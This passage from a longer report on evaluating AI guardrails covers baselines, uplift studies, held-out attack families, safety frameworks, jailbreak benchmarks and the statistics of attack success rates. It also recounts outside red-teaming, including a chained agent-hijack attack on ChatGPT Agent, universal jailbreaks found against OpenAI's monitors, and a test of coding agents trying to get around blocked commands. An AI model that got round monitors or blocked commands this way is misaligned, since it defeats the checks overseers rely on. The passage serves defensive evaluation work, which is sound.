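Even with accurate measurements, a fix can look large or small depending on which system serves as the baseline. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time on a model without guardrails, 10% of the time on the version currently in use and 5% of the time on the new version. The provider can truthfully claim a 94% reduction (18-fold) compared with the unguarded model or a 50% reduction (twofold) compared with the current version.

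The unguarded model is the right baseline for measuring how much risk all the guardrails remove together. The Frontier Model Forum describes estimates of residual risk that start from a system without mitigations. Clymer and colleagues also estimate the risk from an unguarded model, meaning a version trained to answer every request, but only as a step towards estimating how much risk the guarded system adds compared with not releasing it. Judging whether the latest fix was worthwhile requires a comparison with the version already in use. A provider that has improved its guardrails many times will usually measure a larger improvement against the unguarded model, even if the latest change did almost nothing.

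Neither comparison reveals whether the system helps an attacker more than a search engine would. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that red-team reports rarely include this comparison and that many exercises stop as soon as the model produces harmful text. They propose testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. Their main measure is

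uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI.

If people score 20 points on a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, 50 with the unguarded model and 22 with the guarded one, the guardrails have reduced the uplift, measured as the ratio to the ordinary-tools score, from 2.5 to 1.1. Even a perfect filter could not reduce that ratio much below 1, since people could still use the search engine.

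Uplift is closer to what society cares about than an attack success rate, but it is much harder to measure. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need safe substitute tasks, and success on those may not predict success on the real thing. The uplift ratio also becomes unstable when people can do almost nothing without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a score of zero without AI as a special case in which the uplift is infinite, and regard it as a warning that the system has given people a new ability. These experiments can take months, so a provider could hardly run one for every change to a filter. It could more easily run them for major releases and rely on attack success rates in between.

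### Keeping the test separate from the fix

The tester who found the email attack made variations of it and kept some out of the material used to build the fix. Testing on those held-out variations is better than testing on the training examples, but it shows only whether the assistant has learned to resist that attack, not others.

Suppose that a red team has found ten families of attack, each based on a single trick, and that software has written 100 versions of each. If the provider randomly assigns 800 prompts to training and 200 to the test, each family will have about 80 prompts in training and 20 in the test. A filter could learn to recognise these ten tricks and score almost perfectly on the test, yet fail against an eleventh. Although the test prompts are new, information about their families has leaked into the training.

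Splitting by family prevents this. The provider might use six families for training, two for choosing the filter's threshold and two for the final test. Because two families are a small sample of possible tricks, it can repeat the process with different families left out each time. It also needs to make the split before software generates the variations, or a paraphrase of a test prompt may end up in training unnoticed.

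Google's hidden-instruction tests separated training from testing by tool instead of by attack family, and the strongest attack worked far more often with the tool that Gemini had not trained on. The Rapid Response study tested unseen variants, but they came from the same six strategies the filter had learned, so its training and test families were not fully separate.

Deciding which attacks belong to the same family takes judgment, because a request disguised as a play and one disguised as a school lesson look different but may succeed for the same reason. A cautious rule is to group all attacks that came from the same original finding or the same generating program. The provider can also hold back every finding that arrives after it has finished the fix. These are more likely to differ from the training material, although the same testers may keep using their favourite methods.

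Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. If engineers look at the result, adjust the filter and run the test again, they gradually fit the filter to the test even if they never train on its prompts. Prompts from public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data. One solution is to let an outside organisation keep the test secret. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, began a programme in July 2026 in which developers can volunteer models for evaluation on data they have not seen, in an environment isolated from them. The programme covers AI performance on a range of tasks, not guardrails specifically, but a secret test of guardrails could work the same way.

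### What official and industry frameworks require

Several organisations have published frameworks for evaluating AI systems, but providers still have to make some of these decisions themselves, whichever framework they use. The UK AI Security Institute's principles come closest to covering the whole process, with five steps: state the requirements, describe the planned guardrails, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. An accompanying template turns the steps into questions for developers.

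The UK principles distinguish three kinds of guardrail: those that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep dangerous users from accessing the system, and those that maintain the other two over time. Evidence can come from red teaming, fixed datasets or automated attacks, and the institute wants outside organisations to gather or review some of it. The five steps don't include a standard set of prompts or a maximum attack success rate. They can therefore be used for many kinds of harm, but two providers could follow them carefully and still produce results that can't be compared.

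The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 mitigation report is less demanding because it mainly describes what member companies do or are trying out. Its most useful point about test design is that results depend on how closely the test resembles real use, including the testers' financial incentives and how fast they can send queries. It also suggests varying the assumptions in a risk estimate to find out which matter most. Developers decide for themselves how much risk may remain.

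NIST's work is broader. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It treats validity and reliability as the basis for every other quality of a trustworthy system, but it doesn't prescribe a particular red-team test. NIST gives more specific advice in AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks released as an initial public draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining an objective and choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

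The draft concentrates on what models can do, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Researchers at Princeton University want the final version to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend reporting the worst results as well as the average. The worst results matter a great deal for guardrails because a system with an average attack success rate of 1% across ten equally large categories of harm might have a rate of 10% in one category and zero in the rest.

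Official guidance on benchmarks is also of limited help against attackers who adapt. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document in July 2026 that explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, including automated tests of refusals. Other NIST drafts cover parts of the gap. One, from January 2025, deals with managing misuse. Another is for organisations whose needs no standard test meets, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building a custom evaluation from an organisation's own objectives.

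The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the Code or in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission's enforcement measures range from requests for information to recalls of models.

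The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Providers who sign it commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets this as including a description of how the provider will assess and reduce serious risks. The provider must also explain how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers still set this standard themselves, but the requirement makes it harder to release a model without one.

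### Benchmarks with scores and grades

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts covering 12 categories of hazard. Half are available for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official tests. It uses a group of AI models to identify answers that violate the benchmark's rules.

To earn AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", a system must give violating answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 in a test of 12,000. The other grades depend on a reference rate from existing open models. A "Good" system has between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate. If the reference rate were 2%, a provider could reduce violations from 2.8% to 1.1%, a fall of about 61%, and its grade would still be "Good". The grades are therefore more useful for choosing between products than for measuring a fix.

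The benchmark also counts refusals as safe, so a system that refused everything would get an excellent grade. Its prompts are single messages from ordinary or unsophisticated users, so it tests everyday safety rather than resistance to determined attackers.

For such attackers, MLCommons introduced a separate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Its first version, 0.5, scores the safety of a system's answers to plain prompts and to the same prompts after software has applied known jailbreaks. The difference between the two scores is called the resilience gap. Comparing each system with its own baseline is a good way to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the system's general tendency to give unsafe answers.

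The gap can be misleading on its own, however. Suppose one system gives unsafe answers to 40% of plain prompts and 50% of jailbreak prompts, while another gives unsafe answers to 2% and 20%. The second system is safer in both tests but has a larger gap, 18 points compared with 10. A provider should report both rates and the gap. The jailbreaks also come from a prepared set, so a small gap is not evidence that the system would resist someone who adapts to it.

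### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

Many research papers still use three benchmarks from 2024, each of which standardised a different part of the test. HarmBench provided a common set of 510 harmful behaviours, common implementations of automated attacks, and a trained judge. It also fixed the length of the responses that the judge reads. A judge has more chances to find something harmful in a longer response, so success rates from earlier papers, which used different lengths, were often not comparable.

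JailbreakBench used only 100 harmful behaviours and paired them with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, so that researchers could see when a defence refused too much. It also collected the attack prompts in a public archive, which let other researchers repeat an attack exactly and developers train against it.

StrongREJECT focused on the judge. Earlier judges often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and other answers on how specific and convincing they are. Its developers found that many jailbreaks got models to comply but also made their answers worse, much as Anthropic later found with attacks on its filters. Clymer and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 also measures how much help an attacker receives.

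As plain lists of requests, these benchmarks are of little use for comparing heavily guarded models, which refuse nearly all of them. The fourfold disagreement between two judges over the same Llama-3 responses suggests that when attack success rates are this low, the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. The archived jailbreaks have also been public long enough that providers may have trained against them. A researcher can still get a meaningful difference by creating new attacks for each model from the benchmarks' harmful goals, but the result then depends heavily on the quality of those attacks.

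The benchmarks remain useful for small open models with weaker guardrails. The Anthropic study in which AI agents searched for training methods used HarmBench in 2026, and there was plenty of room for improvement. The benchmarks also make reasonable regression tests, since a provider would want to know if an update made its model vulnerable to a well-known attack.

| Framework or benchmark | Unit measured | Attacker assumed | Judge | Treatment of false refusals | Pass mark |
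|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute principles | Evidence that guardrails meet a stated requirement | Developer specifies | Developer chooses | No separate step | Developer justifies its own |
| Safety case by Clymer and colleagues | Time needed to fulfil harmful requests, converted into expected harm | Novice with under $30,000 | Score from 0 to 1, relative to the unguarded model | Outside the risk estimate | Harm threshold set by developer |
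| Frontier Model Forum report | Performance of guardrails singly and together | Often as well equipped as real adversaries, or better | Developer chooses | Describes the trade-off | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Benchmark results, mainly for capabilities | No standard attacker | Evaluator chooses | Evaluator decides | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious risks and the measures against them | Depends on the risk | Provider chooses | No standard measure | Provider's own criteria for acceptable risk |
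| AILuminate 1.0 | Share of answers that violate the rules | Ordinary or unsophisticated user, one message | Group of AI models | Refusals count as safe | Five grades, the highest below 0.1% |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark 0.5 | Fall in safety score under attack | User of known jailbreaks | Automated | Outside the score | None |
| HarmBench | Attack success rate | Set of automated attacks | Trained classifier | Outside the main score | None |
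| JailbreakBench | Attack success rate | Archived or newly submitted jailbreaks | Language model | 100 harmless requests | None |
| StrongREJECT | Usefulness of answers to an attacker | User of known jailbreaks | Language model or trained classifier | Outside the score | None |

Of these, only AILuminate has a numerical standard that applies to every provider, and it does not test jailbreaks. GovAI concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether guardrails against biological misuse are effective. It proposes combining results on access controls, model behaviour and monitoring into "safeguard levels", each suited to a certain kind of attacker. The requirements would get stricter as models become more capable of helping with biological harm. The levels are only a sketch so far, so each provider must choose and defend its own pass mark.

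## Calculating the improvement and how certain it is

A provider that tests its old and new systems under the same conditions gets two attack success rates. It can describe the difference between them in several ways that are all correct but leave very different impressions.

### Points, percentages and multiples

In Anthropic's automated test of its 2025 filters, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The absolute reduction is the first rate minus the second, or 81.6 percentage points. Dividing this by the original rate gives the relative reduction, 95%. Dividing the original rate by the new one gives the fold reduction, about 20. If another provider's fix cuts a success rate from 2% to 0.1%, the relative and fold reductions are the same, but the absolute reduction is only 1.9 points.

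The absolute reduction is the share of all attacks that a fix stops. Out of 1,000 attacks like those in the test, the first fix stops 816 and the second stops 19. A provider needs this figure to judge whether a fix is worth the false refusals it causes. The relative reduction is the share of previously successful attacks that now fail. It helps compare categories of harm that started with different attack success rates.

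The fold reduction measures the change in the attacker's effort. If tries are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate. The first fix raises that number from about 1.2 to 23, and the second raises it from 50 to 1,000. The attacker therefore faces much more work after the second fix, even though it stops far fewer attacks in the test.

Fold reductions are erratic when few attacks succeed. If 40 attacks worked before a fix and 2 work afterwards, the reduction is 20-fold. With 1 success afterwards it would be 40-fold, and with none it would be infinite, while the relative reduction would rise only from 95% to 97.5% and then 100%. The figure also depends on whether a report counts successful attacks or refusals. Anthropic could have said that its system's refusals rose from 14% to 95.6%, a nearly sevenfold increase. A reader who has both rates can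 calculate any of these figures, but can't recover the rates from "95% fewer" alone.

### How much of the difference could be chance

A test uses a sample of the attacks people might try, so its result would be somewhat different with another sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this uncertainty with every score. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on separate sets of n₁ and n₂ prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

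(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

If 20 of 200 attacks succeed on the old system and 10 of 200 on the new one, the success rate has halved, from 10% to 5%. The 95% confidence interval for this 5-point drop runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the fix may have done nothing, or it may have lowered the rate by about twice the measured amount.

The provider can work out in advance how many prompts it needs. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the fix really has the expected effect, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number for each version is

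n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 prompts per version, while detecting one from 1% to 0.5%, also a halving, takes about 4,670. Kaur calculates that a test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect the smaller fall less than a quarter of the time.

Running the same prompts on both systems gives a more precise estimate of the improvement. In the example with 200 attacks, suppose 8 of the 10 that beat the new system also beat the old one. The fix then stopped 12 attacks and let through 2 that used to fail. If the fix had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The interval for the improvement narrows to 1.4–8.6 points, so the same two success rates are now fairly good evidence that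 the fix works.

This calculation is McNemar's test. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for tool-using AI agents, specifies the test for comparing versions on identical cases. The paper also keeps technical failures such as timeouts separate from successful defences, and doesn't average success rates across benchmarks that define success differently. Its main tables give no confidence intervals, but the paper doesn't call any difference statistically significant without a test.

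Asking the model each question several times also makes its score more precise. In an example from Miller where prompts vary evenly from easy to hard, averaging two answers per prompt reduces the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. A provider can check its whole procedure by comparing the old system with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from the same model. If this comparison regularly shows an improvement, the procedure is flawed.

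Testing a fix on many categories of harm also makes false positives more likely. If the fix does nothing and the provider tests it on 20 independent categories, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the 5% level is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can correct for this with Holm's method, which uses the p-value for each category (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference). The method compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those a provider might prefer to leave out.

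None of these intervals accounts for scoring errors or differences in the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests produced an apparent success rate of 100% when scored by a check for refusal phrases, but 50% when scored by an AI judge.

### When test prompts resemble one another

The formulas above also assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. In practice, red teams write a few attacks and software turns each into dozens of variations, so if one variation works, others like it probably will too.

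Miller measured the effect on ordinary benchmarks using Anthropic models. One benchmark has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a margin of error only about half as wide as it should have been, because they provided only as much information as about 700 independent questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin was three times as wide as the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The paper's own remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

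Kaur uses a simple approximation for the loss of information:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similarly prompts from the same family behave, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical results).

This matters for Anthropic's fall from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had 5,681 held-out attacks, but all of them aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The paper's error bars are calculated as if the attacks were independent, which would put the 4.4% within about half a point either way. In the team's earlier bounty, however, some questions were much harder to get answered than others. More than 30 reports got the easiest question answered, while only four succeeded on the hardest. If ρ were only 0.05, the 5,681 attacks would give about as much information as 190 independent ones,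 and the range for the 4.4% would be roughly 1.5% to 7.3%. The 20-fold reduction could then be anything from about 12-fold to nearly 60-fold. The value of ρ is a guess, and ten questions are too few for a precise calculation. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate an 82-point fall, so the filters clearly worked on these questions, even though the 20-fold figure is only approximate.

### What a test with no failures establishes

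Good guardrails often block every attack in a test. The usual formula for a confidence interval then gives zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the true attack success rate is certain to be zero. The rule of three is a simple replacement. If the true success rate is p, the chance that no attack succeeds in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the exact limit is 0.57%.

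To calculate how far a clean result shifts the odds between two possible failure rates, Kaur's July 2026 preprint uses the likelihood ratio

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

For 458 clean prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about one-tenth, so the odds shift tenfold toward the lower rate. The table gives the number of clean, independent trials Kaur calculates are needed to meet several standards. In the last three rows, the alternative is half the rate at the top of the column.

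| Standard for a clean result | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift twofold toward half the rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

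Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift. At a rate of 1%, that takes 915 prompts, which is feasible. At 0.001%, even a twofold shift takes more than the 100,000 prompts Kaur treats as a practical maximum. For a harm that rare, a developer needs other kinds of evidence, or a stricter judge that provides more failures to measure by also counting borderline answers.

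If a model gives no harmful answers to 138 prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% double. But a 0.5% rate still means 5,000 harmful answers per million such requests, which might be tolerable for rude jokes but would be alarming for weapons instructions. The table is therefore most useful to a provider that has already decided which failure rate it could accept.

The sample sizes also depend heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose the 300 clean trials were 12 families of 25 similar prompts, with ρ at 0.1. The effective sample size would be about 88, and the upper limit would be about 3.4% instead of 1%. If all prompts in a family always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 12 independent trials, and a failure rate of 22% would remain possible. Kaur acknowledges the problem and warns that putting an effective sample size into these formulas is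 only a rough guide, but the main table assumes independence. A test that software expanded from a few templates would need more trials than the table lists, 3.4 times as many in this example.

Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 counts harmful results by prompt but not by response. The company tested 328 prompts and found that four produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The harm rate per response matters most to users because they receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

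Kaur counts a human expert's whole attack campaign as one trial, because a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, are not a hundred independent tests. One campaign can still provide more evidence than a large benchmark. If a team would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single campaign that fails to break the system shifts the odds ninefold toward the system being acceptable, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure shifts the odds only 1.5-fold.

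These percentages are illustrative. To estimate the first one for a real team, a developer would have to have the team test a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports such a result. The second is even harder to estimate because it requires a system everyone agrees is acceptable. The argument is a good reason to pay for several skilled, separate teams when a harm is rare, but it can't yet provide trustworthy numbers.

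### Checking a published comparison

A comparison can be uncertain even with hundreds of thousands of queries, as Anthropic's tests of its newer filters show. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries with separate input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000 queries with an exchange filter, which reads the question and answer together. The rates are 0.0187 and 0.0088 per thousand queries, a 2.1-fold difference. Anthropic said publicly that the exchange filter "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half", but didn't give an interval.

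An exact test can show how easily this could happen by chance. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 226/921 chance, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange filter's share of the queries. The probability of two or fewer turning up there is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange filter would thus occur about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from the exchange filter being about twice as vulnerable to its being one-nineteenth as vulnerable. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. They found two, and the result would have been significant at the 5% level only if they had found none.

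The same test on the final system, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, gives a probability of about 0.15 despite a 3.7-fold difference. Pooling all three later systems, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives somewhat stronger evidence, with a one-sided probability of about 0.045. But pooling means choosing the grouping after seeing the results and combining systems that faced different questions and rewards.

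The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest, because a tester who finds one weakness can look for similar ones. Several of the 13 vulnerabilities may therefore come from the same idea, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people found them. They also counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for other purposes. This is sensible, but a filter that blocks more attempts could bring more users above 5%, which would increase its query count and lower its vulnerability rate.

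The filters also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this hardly affects the comparison, since earlier work found that the filters mattered more than the model. They may be right, but a more capable model might give better answers to a disguised question, which would make the exchange filter look worse than it is. The model might also have better safety training, which would make the filter look better than it is. The results are consistent with the exchange filter's plausible technical advantage, but they are weak evidence for a specific figure such as twofold.

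### What the refusals cost

False refusals are easier to judge as counts than as percentages. Anthropic reports refusal rates of 0.38% for its original filters and 0.05% for the final system, an 87% drop. Per million harmless conversations, the original filters would refuse 3,800 and the final system would refuse 500.

Whether 3,800 refusals are too many depends on how common attacks are. If ten of every million conversations were serious attacks, cutting their success rate from 86% to 4.4% would stop about eight. The provider would refuse about 470 harmless conversations for each attack it stopped. With 500 refusals and the same protection, it would refuse about 60. Such a ratio may be reasonable for preventing a chemical attack but far too high for preventing an insult.

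The estimate of 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations is very uncertain, because it rests on roughly 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, a difference that Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. If they used the usual 5% significance level and a symmetric confidence interval, the interval must include zero and therefore extend to at least 0.76 percentage points, or 7,600 extra refusals per million. The lack of significance does not mean that the filters caused no extra refusals. If the same conversations went through both systems, a paired test might have shown that they did, because adding filters is very unlikely to make a system refuse less, and 19 changes in one direction would be difficult to attribute to chance.

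The two rates may also count different things, since the older one is a share of conversations and the newer one a share of queries. If a query is a single message and refusals are independent, a conversation with eight messages would have about a 0.4% chance of a refusal under the new system, the same as under the old one. The 87% figure could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because the older filters in that test covered only chemical weapons, while the newer system has rules for the full range of weapons. Sharma and colleagues report a false refusal rate of about 1.74%, or 17,400 per million, for a version built with the same methods as the older filters but with the broader rules.

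### Measuring the attacker's time and money

Some evaluators measure how long it takes to break a system instead of using success rates. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse.

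The time it takes to break a guardrail reflects its purpose more closely than a success rate does, because determined attackers keep trying until something works. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so measuring only whether testers broke the system would show no progress. The time also indicates where a provider has concentrated its efforts. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests.

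Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent inventing that attack. The comparison also uses only one time per model, and a single time depends heavily on luck. If an attacker has a constant chance of success per minute, the times for two equally strong systems will differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The times probably vary less when experts work through a list of known methods. The increase is very likely real, but several testers would have to attack each model to establish whether it was 10-fold or 100-fold.

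How evaluators count the hours can matter even more than luck. One tester found the only serious vulnerability in Anthropic's final system after 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An attacker as good as that tester might need 30 hours, while testers hired at random would need about 1,700 hours in total per vulnerability. Averaging only over successful testers leaves out the hours spent by everyone who gave up.

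The rule of three also applies to time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in those 1,736 hours, so if the chance per hour were constant, the true rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours. That assumption is doubtful, because a hundred people who each try for 17 hours may never think of what one expert would after several hundred hours.

Improvement could also be measured in money, but bounty payments understate what a criminal would have to pay people to find a jailbreak. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the bounty on its prototype filters without receiving a universal jailbreak. On the third day of the public challenge that followed, it announced a $20,000 prize for one, and it had a winner by the end of the week. It eventually paid $55,000 to four successful participants or teams. These payments work out at about $20 per estimated hour in the bounty and $15 in the challenge, well below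 what skilled security testers usually charge. Many participants presumably took part for the puzzle or the recognition.

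## Retesting the fixed system and deciding whether to release it

When the provider retests the system after a fix, it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. For the email assistant that put a scammer's link into its summaries, testers begin with the original malicious emails. They have to send each one several times, and more often if the attack worked less reliably before the fix. An attack that used to succeed 60% of the time would fail five times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) if the fix did nothing. For an attack that used to succeed 10% of the time, testers would need 29 failures in a row before the chance of seeing them from an unchanged system fell below 5% (0.9²⁹).

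If all the original attacks fail, testers try the held-out ones. They also send ordinary emails to check that the assistant still passes on legitimate requests and writes accurate summaries. Skilled human attackers come last, because their time is expensive and a script can find the easy weaknesses overnight. They should attack the complete product and be free to change their approach as they go. If they succeed and the engineers change the system again, the provider has to repeat the earlier tests, since the second change may have undone the first. After all this testing, the provider compares the results with the limits it wrote down at the start.

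### Why closed findings reopen

In software development, a regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. AI providers can do the same by saving the attacks behind every fixed finding and rerunning them before each release.

An update can make a fixed attack work again even if nobody changes the original fix. The email provider might switch to a cheaper model, delete a warning while shortening the system prompt, or let the assistant read calendar invitations, where the same hidden text could succeed. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, any jailbreak that only the stricter filter had stopped could in principle have started working.

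Resistance to jailbreaks can also vary a good deal within one family of models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, and two cheaper ones, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how all three models did on the same fixed set of jailbreaks without the filters used with them in OpenAI's products. The table gives the share of attacks each model refused, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

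| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Sol failed on 18.7% of the severe biology attacks, about ten times as often as Astra, although OpenAI released Sol later. A customer who moved from Astra to Luna to save money would get a model that failed 15 times as often on these attacks. Luna's cyber score was fairly good, but OpenAI suspects that some of its higher scores reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

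GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are a poor baseline because OpenAI generated the attacks to beat its earlier models. The test is more informative about Astra, because half the attacks came from an attacking model that supplied none of the training data. OpenAI published only the combined results, but even if all of Astra's cyber failures came from that half, it would have refused 83% of those attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to Astra's replies.

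A provider can't insist on a perfect score in a regression test. If each of 200 fixed attacks still works 1% of the time, at least one will succeed in 87% of runs. It is more sensible to run the old and new versions side by side and investigate any attack that now works more often.

The tests also change. After launching Astra, OpenAI slightly revised a test of whether a coding agent tries to get around a blocked command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases on the first version and 7.3% on the revised one. OpenAI reran both the older and newer models on the revised test. Comparing the newer models' new results with the old 5% baseline would have understated their improvement.

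OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. The tests no longer help to compare models, but they could still be used as regression tests to detect a drop from the expected near-perfect score.

### Outside testers in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how two government bodies tested the company's systems. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

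CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in an AI agent product. They looked useless to an attacker at first because of the product's other protections, but CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. Under certain circumstances, the combined attack let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. It worked about half the time. A reviewer who rated the two vulnerabilities separately could reasonably have given both a low priority, which is a good reason to test the whole product.

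OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't report whether CAISI attacked the patched version, so the published record doesn't show how well the fix worked.

The UK institute, AISI, repeatedly retested OpenAI's guardrails against biological misuse. It began attacking prototypes in May 2025. OpenAI strengthened the guardrails in response, AISI attacked again, and the two met roughly every week until after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI had much better access than a criminal would. It saw OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off account bans so that testers could keep working.

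AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some required changes to the product's engineering or to how it enforced policy, while others led OpenAI to retrain its filters. In several cases, a mistake in the product's configuration, rather than a fault in the filters, let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model and filters alone would probably have missed these mistakes.

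OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks that AISI found against its monitors both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. The jailbreaks are useful as a regression test, but a good score on them would mainly confirm that OpenAI had fixed known weaknesses.

According to OpenAI, AISI believes the full system became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary user would probably be banned before succeeding. AISI could evidently still find such jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives no figures for how much longer this took.

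Another outside group, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI also criticised the design for relying so heavily on monitoring that a monitoring failure might defeat the other protections. That warning may have been more useful to OpenAI than the three findings, but a count of successful attacks would not have included it.

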